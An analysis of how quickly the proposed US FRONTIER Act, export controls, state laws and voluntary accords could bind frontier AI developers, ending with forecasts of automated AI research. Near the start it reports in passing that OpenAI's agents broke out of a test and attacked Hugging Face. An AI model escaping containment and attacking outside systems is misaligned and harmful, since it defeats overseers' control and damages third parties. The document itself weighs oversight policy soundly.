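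July was a late start for the bill, with the August break and the fall campaign ahead. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted new language on containing AI systems, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The bill was still in committee on September 9. A week later, Trahan was still pressing House leaders to take up AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The House did not vote on the bill that month.

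After the election she revised the bill instead, releasing an outline on November 19 and promising the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, describes the main additions. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer failed to control catastrophic risks. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

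The July bill will almost certainly lapse in early January, because one lead sponsor is rewriting it and the other has not yet committed to the changes.

### What would bind, and when

The dates below come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They may change in the rewrite, but they are the best guide until Trahan releases the new text.

The bill divides frontier developers by size. A *large* frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a *very large* one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Bigger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones. The bill has no general effective date, so any provision without its own date would take effect on enactment.

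| Duty or power | Applies to | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | Enactment |
| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident threatens lives | All frontier developers | Enactment |
| Emergency orders | Secretary of commerce | Enactment |
| Ban on certain state rules | States | Enactment |
| Report on a serious incident within 72 hours | All frontier developers | When the new office opens a reporting system, due at 180 days |
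| Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | When the office opens a reporting system, due at 180 days |
| Safety framework, independent auditor and registration | Large developers | One year after enactment |
| Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier | Very large developers | One year after the office licenses the first verifier |

The bill would require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. The Justice Department could seek up to $1 million a day for a missing report without waiting for any rule. But the early reports could contain little about risk, because they would have to include only the risk assessments that a developer carries out under its safety framework, and no framework is due for the first year.

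A developer would also have to publish a report when it substantially modifies a model. The office would have 180 days to write a rule defining a substantial modification. Until then, companies would have to use the bill's own definition, under which a change is substantial if it significantly alters how they deploy the model and calls for a new risk assessment.

**Incident reports.** Developers would have to report serious incidents, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the loss of control of a model. They must use the office's reporting system, so they have nothing to comply with until it opens. CISA's cyberattack reporting requirement also depends on the agency acting first, but this office would not have to finish a rule before taking reports. It could open a secure web form while still drafting the rest.

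A **safety framework** sets out how a developer assesses and controls *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

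The office is supposed to set minimum requirements for frameworks six months before the frameworks are due. If it misses that deadline, developers must still publish their frameworks and follow them. They would work from the statute's list of topics, which includes how they secure model weights and how they decide whether to release a model. The list mostly requires developers to describe what they do and doesn't set a standard for how cautious they must be. A developer could therefore comply with a weak framework until the office issued its requirements.

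**Audits.** Large developers must hire an auditor by the same date to check that they follow their frameworks. The bill sets no deadline for the first audit report. An auditor who starts on the day a company publishes its framework would have little to examine, so useful reports would probably come closer to two years after enactment.

After the first year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has registered by filing a statement in the form the office prescribes. If the office had not produced the form by then, every large developer would technically be in violation, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. A court would be unlikely to punish them, but the risk gives the industry a reason to want the office ready on time.

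An *independent verification organization*, a private body with a federal license, would judge whether a company's framework and other precautions are good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. Independent verification is the bill's most demanding routine check and has the least certain start date. The office can't license anyone until it finishes a licensing rule. Applicants must then show that they are independent of the AI industry, which could rule out many of the people who know how to test these models. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, and the duty to undergo this check can't begin until the office grants one.

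The office could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after it was published. If companies learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

### Three rules in 180 days

The office would have to finish three rules, on frameworks, verifiers and modifications, within 180 days of enactment. The bill requires notice and comment for all three. Two full OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the proposals and respond to comments. OIRA could work faster, and the office could take comments for only 30 days, but the schedule would still be very tight for a subject on which the government has never written rules.

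The bill doesn't authorize an interim final rule. The office could claim good cause because the deadline is so tight, but courts accept that argument only sometimes and could strike down the office's first rules if they reject it.

The official in charge would be a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The bill creates this post in one line of its definitions, which says only that the secretary of commerce appoints the under secretary. The appointment should be quick because, unlike the department's other under secretaries, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

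Nothing else in the bill sets up the office. It authorizes no money and gives the office no special power to hire quickly or pay more. By contrast, the June draft gave most of this work to the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center, which had its own part of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the standard federal scale. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but the center would have started with a staff.

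The only income the July bill provides is a registration fee, which can cover only the cost of running the registry. Developers would not have to pay it until a year after enactment, six months after the rules are due.

If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the rules would be due on December 28. The new fiscal year would start in October, probably under a continuing resolution, so the office might reach its deadline without an appropriation of its own. Even if it had money on the first day, three rounds of hiring at the average federal speed would take until the end of April 2028.

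The department could avoid much of this delay by lending staff and by starting work before the law passed, as it did with the CHIPS program. But the president at the time supported that program, and the Trump administration might not make the same effort for an AI law from a Democratic Congress.

Besides writing rules, the under secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer, license the verifiers and settle disputes over what companies may black out in public reports. The first report to Congress on incidents would be due by January 1, 2028. If the bill passed in July 2027, the deadline for opening the reporting system would fall only four days before that, so the drafters probably expected the bill to pass earlier.

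Trahan acknowledges that oversight depends on having the staff and tools to do it. The timetable for her new version will depend more on whether it funds them than on how long its deadlines are.

### Emergency orders from the first day

The secretary of commerce could immediately use one power, the power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

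The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days. Together, the two orders could restrict a model for about four and a half months before the secretary had to make a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

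The secretary must consult the under secretary before issuing the order, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. If the under secretary's post were still empty, a developer could argue that the order was unlawful. The secretary could prevent that by appointing someone on the day of enactment. Getting evidence about the model quickly would be harder. The bill lets the secretary issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, but a final order needs written facts to support it, and gathering them requires people who can test advanced systems.

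The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials could use such a power to shut down models for political reasons, and argues that the government should have to defend a shutdown before a judge. Under the July bill, a developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but courts could hear only constitutional objections to a provisional one, so a developer might lose the use of a model for six weeks before any judge considered the evidence. Requiring a judge's approval first would fix this but would delay shutdowns.

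From the first day, this section of the bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### State rules would end before most federal duties began

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. This ban has no end date, while the one in the June draft would have lasted three years. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

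The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state could argue that it protects duties already in force when the bill becomes law. The sponsors evidently meant otherwise, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. Courts would have to settle the question, and states might hesitate to enforce their laws in the meantime.

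If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would override state law before most of the federal duties started. No government could require a developer to report most serious incidents for at least several months, or to publish a safety framework for a year. Many companies would probably keep their frameworks, since they would soon need one again, but they could weaken them without breaking any law.

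States might also have to wait to enforce the federal duties. Their attorneys general may sue developers only if they opt in under the office's regulations, which the bill allows but does not require the office to write. The office could delay those regulations indefinitely if it were short of staff or did not want states involved.

Congress could close the gap by delaying the ban in each area until the matching federal duty begins. Trahan's November outline, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes, instead uses *floor preemption*, in which state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal act. Floor preemption should remove most of the gap, but the wording will matter because a court might have to decide in the first year whether a state's framework law is stricter than a federal duty that has not yet started.

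The change could also slow the bill's passage. The main thing the July version offered the industry was a single national standard, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. If stricter state laws survive, companies have less reason to support the bill and Republicans have less reason to vote for it.

### Getting a new version through Congress

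A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, said he and the incoming committee heads planned to "hit the ground running in January," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But Democrats have not agreed on who should write the legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI. Other senior Democrats were noncommittal, and Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said taking the subject away from existing committees made no sense.

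Cruz also said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, which matters because Democrats will need at least four Republican votes for cloture. The definition of that risk may be one of the easier points to agree on. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has been offering lawmakers its own draft bill, which uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to the Cato Institute.

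President Trump is a bigger obstacle, because his administration favors light regulation and he could veto the bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them to override a veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

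A bill introduced in January 2027 could pass by July, but only if the parties and the president agreed early. Attaching it to the annual defense authorization bill might be more realistic. If it became law that way in December 2027, the frameworks it requires would be due in December 2028.

### Three illustrative timelines

The timelines in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts. All three assume that a member of Congress introduces a bill on January 5, 2027, with the same deadlines as the July version. They also assume that the office licenses the first verifier six months after finishing its rules, and that the verifier's first report comes six months after a company has to hire it.

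The middle column uses the average delay of 508 days for significant rules with statutory deadlines. The right-hand column assumes that Congress passes the bill at the end of its term and that the office takes two and a half to four years to write the rules.

| | Fast passage, every deadline met | Fast passage, late rules | Late passage, slow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment, when transparency reports begin | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 | December 15, 2028 |
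| Three rules finished | December 28, 2027 | May 2029 | June 2031 to December 2032 |
| Frameworks due | July 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 | December 15, 2029 |
| First verifier licensed | June 2028 | November 2029 | December 2031 to June 2033 |
| Very large developers must have a verifier | June 2029 | November 2030 | December 2032 to June 2034 |
| First verifier's report | December 2029 | May 2031 | June 2033 to December 2034 |
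| Lead time for frameworks | 18 months | 18 months | 35 months |
| Lead time for verifiers | 30 months | About 46 months | 71 to 89 months |

Counting from the FRONTIER Act's first introduction in July 2026 adds about five and a half months to each lead time.

The left-hand column is unlikely, because agencies miss most of their statutory deadlines and this office would start with almost nothing. If Congress acts quickly, the middle column is more plausible, though even that may be optimistic because a 180-day deadline is unusually short.

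The statute would set the date for frameworks, so late rules would not change it. In the right-hand column, developers would work under their own frameworks for at least a year and a half before the office told them what a framework must contain. Changing their procedures then could be expensive, so they would have a strong reason to argue that the rule should match what they were already doing.

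The next president takes office in January 2029, before very large developers need a verifier in any of the three timelines. New officials could not postpone the framework date by rule, which is what NHTSA has proposed to do with automatic braking. But they could easily delay the verifiers by rewriting the licensing rule or granting licenses slowly. Congress could guard against this by setting a fixed date for hiring a verifier and saying what happens if none has a license by then. For example, it could require the government's testing center to do the first assessments.

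### Kill switches and bans on superintelligence

Some members of Congress want stronger measures than those in the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring reports that some members of both parties support mandatory kill switches, which would let someone shut down an AI system, and bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bills with these aims include the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

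Stronger measures would not necessarily take longer to become binding. Congress could make a ban effective on the day of enactment, as it did with the criminal ban in the Take It Down Act. But developers would need to know what the ban prohibited. They could comply at once with a ban on training above a stated amount of computing power. If the law instead banned "superintelligence" and left an agency to define the word, it might have little practical effect until the agency finished a rule, and experts disagree about how to recognize such a system.

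A kill-switch requirement would raise more technical questions, such as how fast a shutdown must work, who may order it and whether it must reach copies running on customers' computers. Congress could set a starting date and let companies answer these questions, or wait for an agency to write a standard. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders avoid part of this problem by requiring a particular developer to stop a particular model and letting the developer choose how, but this works only if the developer still controls every copy.

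## What could bind AI developers sooner than a new federal law?

Export controls and state laws can bind AI developers sooner than the FRONTIER Act, though each covers only part of what the act would require. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best AI models within hours, then lifted the controls 18 days later. States take longer, but California went from a bill to binding duties on frontier developers in just under a year.

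The table measures time for federal actions from the day the government issued or announced them, because most of the earlier work happens out of public view. For state laws, it measures from introduction, except in Illinois, where it measures from the governor's signature.

| Action | Clock starts | Companies must act | Time | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | Hours | Lifted June 30, 2026 |
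| Interim rule on remote use of AI chips | November 15, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 4 days | In force |
| President Biden's order on reports from AI developers | October 30, 2023 | Late January 2024 | About 90 days | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Export rule on model weights | January 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025 | 4 months | Never enforced |
| California's SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 11.8 months | In force |
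| New York's RAISE Act | March 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 21.9 months | About to take effect |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months | Not yet due |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Never | No legal duty | Voluntary |

### The export order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which let the government require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. BIS usually controls a product by issuing a rule, but it can also send one company an *is-informed letter*, telling it that it needs a license for particular exports. BIS can send the letter without a proposal or comment period.

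Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered Mythos 5, a model with an exceptional ability to exploit software flaws, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. It barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

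Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government had learned from Amazon of a way around Fable's safeguards that could unlock Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

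On June 26 Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. If that report is right, the threat of another order gives those promises more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge.

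An export order can cut off access, but it is poorly suited to setting safety standards. This one formally restricted only foreign nationals. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the model internally. Export controls also do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

### Was the order legal?

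Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

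Neither fits the order well. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Congress has considered giving BIS power over remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

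The government's best reply is that a model able to write working attack code can give a foreign user much the same help as a controlled technical document. Export law already treats showing such a document to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains this analogy but says it is unclear whether current law supports it. With a cloud model, the weights stay on American servers and foreign users get only the ability to use them.

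No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order with a weak legal basis can therefore achieve its purpose before a judge reviews it. That helps in a real emergency, but it leaves a company with little protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would have a clearer legal basis and give the developer a hearing.

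BIS could make its approach more predictable without waiting for Congress. According to Mondaq, the agency could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know which models needed a license, although the dispute over remote access would remain.

### The November rule on AI chips

Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced American AI chips, but many have rented time on them in other countries' data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule against this on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when it appeared in the Federal Register (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives January 19, 2027, as the end of the comment period, two months after the rule became binding.

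BIS can move this fast because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual procedure. BIS cites a section of the 2018 act that lets it issue final rules without taking comments first, so it does not need the good cause or foreign affairs exemptions.

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the data center can't or won't say enough about its customers, BIS will presume the supplier knew. Data centers that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the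 United States.

The new rule took effect four days after its release, but it came 18 months after BIS announced, in May 2025, that it would stop enforcing the previous rule and write a replacement. According to the announcement of the new rule, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Skipping public comment does not shorten the time officials take to decide what they want.

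WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate rentals of computing power. BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. Data center operators may have an even stronger complaint about fairness. BIS now says an older restriction already applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center's chips, and it tells companies that broke it to report themselves. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), that would mean some rentals had been illegal since 2023, although the 2023 rule did not expressly mention them.

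The rule could slow Chinese AI developers by making computing power harder to rent, but it does not require an American developer to test a model or publish a safety plan. It also removed the only export control that had covered models directly. BIS had introduced that control in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It was a worldwide license requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) says companies had until May 15, 2025, to meet most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule repealed most of it, including the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

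BIS can use the same power to loosen controls just as quickly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Supporters of export controls reply that officials need this flexibility because technology changes quickly. But companies have to plan around rules that the current administration or a new one can reverse within days.

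### Executive orders and the Defense Production Act

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can impose a duty on a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

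The statute presidents have tried to use for AI is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, direct the supply of scarce materials and collect information about industries that matter for defense. In October 2023 President Biden used the power to collect information when he ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Commerce had 90 days to put the requirement in place. In September 2024 it proposed a rule for regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

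Critics argued that Congress meant the act to help the military get supplies and that Biden was using it to regulate a new technology. His supporters could reply that the government can't judge what AI means for defense if it doesn't know what companies are building. That argument is fairly strong for requiring reports but much weaker for imposing safety standards. No provision of the act clearly lets a president set testing requirements or forbid a company to release a model. A president might try to control computing power as a scarce material, but that would require a very broad reading of the act and would probably be challenged in court. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

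The government can also require safety measures in its contracts, which bind a company as soon as it signs. These requirements reach only companies that want the government's business, and officials can use the same purchasing power to punish a company. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the administration labeled the company a risk to the defense supply chain. It told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

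In April an appeals court declined to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The court was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict and described the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In a separate case, a judge later called the government's evidence for these actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Publishing the same safety terms for every AI supplier in advance would reduce the risk that officials single out one company.

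### Why states can move faster

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 1, 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September. Its first version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing center. Wiener added the main duties for developers in July, and they became binding less than six months later.

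Wiener had done much of the work on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, the lead time is about 23 months instead of 12. SB 53 requires less of companies, which probably helped it become law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

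Legislative calendars help states act quickly. California's legislature normally finishes its work for the year by mid-September, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto the last bills. Most new laws take effect the following January 1. The Illinois legislature aims to finish by May 31, so its governor signs many bills in the summer, including SB 315 in July 2026. State senates also have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills, and Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office in all three states.

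California also saved time by making the law's main duties apply without further rules. The state had to set up a way to receive incident reports, but it did not first have to write a rule defining a safe model, because the law lets developers choose their own safety standards.

New York was slower. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after the bill's introduction, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The legislature passed those changes in early 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further by adding outside audits, but they don't start until 2028.

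More states may follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues write that states may move faster than Congress. A state that introduced a copy of SB 53 in January 2027 and kept to California's schedule would have binding rules in force by January 2028. That is six months before frameworks would be due under the FRONTIER Act, even if Congress passed it by July. A copy would change little for companies that already follow California's law, but it would let another attorney general enforce similar duties.

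### The case against relying on states

AI companies complain that they could face 50 sets of rules. State deadlines for reporting incidents already differ. California normally allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, though a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. Complying would be much harder if two states required incompatible tests, or if one prohibited a safety measure that another required. The three laws on frontier developers mostly avoid such conflicts because they require similar documents.

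State powers are also limited. A state can't control exports, and its officials normally can't see the classified information needed to judge some weapons risks. A $1 million fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at more than $900 billion in 2026. However, a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could cost it more than the fine in lost business.

State laws can also be replaced before they take effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law covering matters such as hiring and lending, due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

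President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides laws like Colorado's when they conflict.

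EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. EPIC is right that an executive order can't do so by itself. But a state may still weaken its law to protect its funding or avoid an expensive lawsuit. A federal statute overriding state law would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than anything the president can do alone.

### Promises from the companies

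Companies can agree to a safety measure in a single meeting. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and no court can order it to hire the auditor.

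The administration had already been working on voluntary standards under an executive order of June 2. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had sent AI companies a draft by July 27. That took eight weeks, much less time than an agency would need to propose a rule. But the companies could comment on the draft, which was not yet public.

AI developers sometimes comply with voluntary government requests. In June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI said this should not become the usual practice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government choosing his customers. The export order against Anthropic may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, since it had just seen what could happen to a company without the government's approval.

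Skeptics say companies will keep voluntary promises only until a competitor gains an advantage by breaking them. Supporters can point to the carmakers that agreed to install brake interlocks before Congress required them. The interlock was a cheap device with a clear test, while an AI company may have to delay a valuable product over a risk that is hard to measure. A public promise can also have some legal force. If a company tells customers that an outside auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the Federal Trade Commission can sue it for deception. The company could avoid such a suit by openly withdrawing the promise.

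In July, the administration was also considering an independent regulator for AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private body can fine stockbrokers because federal law requires most of them to join it. An AI version could start quickly with companies that volunteered, but Congress would need to pass a similar law for it to bind a developer that refused to join.

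## Would federal rules arrive before the AI systems they are meant for?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over research at the leading AI companies in 2027. If they are right, most of the FRONTIER Act's duties would start too late for the first systems that can do this, even if Congress passed the bill by mid-2027. But if AI won't outperform top professionals until about 2050, the median answer in one survey of experts, Congress has plenty of time.

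### How to compare the dates

The rules arrive before the AI system if S + L < A, where S is the date a member of Congress introduces the bill, L is the lead time and A is the date the system arrives. All three are uncertain, so the answer is a probability.

Suppose a senator introduces a bill in January 2027, and its lead time is equally likely to be two, three or five years. For the arrival date, this example uses an August 2026 forecast by Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He gave a 60% chance that an *automated coder* would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Assume that none exists in January 2027 and that the chance rises evenly between these dates, by 20 percentage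 points a year until 2030 and 4 points a year after that.

| Lead time | Rules bind | Chance that rules come first | Rules bind if the bill starts a year later | Chance that rules come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2029 | 60% | January 2030 | 40% |
| 3 years | January 2030 | 40% | January 2031 | 36% |
| 5 years | January 2032 | 32% | January 2033 | 28% |
| Average | | 44% | | 35% |

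Starting a year later lowers the chance that rules arrive before the AI systems by 20 percentage points if the lead time is two years, but by only 4 points if it is longer. The drop is smaller with a longer lead time because Halstead's forecast is that the systems will probably arrive before 2030, and a slow rule would be too late for that even without the delay.

Congress could realistically take a year or more to pass a comprehensive AI law. At a panel on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said he was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, did not expect a bill to become law in that time either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

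The example also assumes that Congress eventually passes the bill. If the chance of that were only 50%, the 44% would fall to 22%. And it treats the lead time and the arrival date as unrelated, though a frightening advance in AI might make Congress move faster.

The chance that the rules come first depends even more on when the AI is forecast to arrive than on the delay. Halstead and his colleagues now expect much faster progress than they did in August. A purely illustrative forecast might put the chance of an automated coder at 50% by January 2028, 75% by 2029, 85% by 2030, 90% by 2031, 92% by 2032 and 94% by 2033. Under that forecast, the rules would have a 16% chance of coming first, or 10% if the bill started a year later.

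### What forecasters expect

Several forecasters changed their minds in November because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

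Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had given mid-2028 as co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a stronger system, a *superhuman AI researcher*, would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both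 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The date is a company target, not a forecast. OpenAI describes the system as one that can make further progress in AI research, which it could do without being better than every human researcher.

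Other predictions concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most of what people can do. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define the term, so it will be hard to say next year whether he was right.

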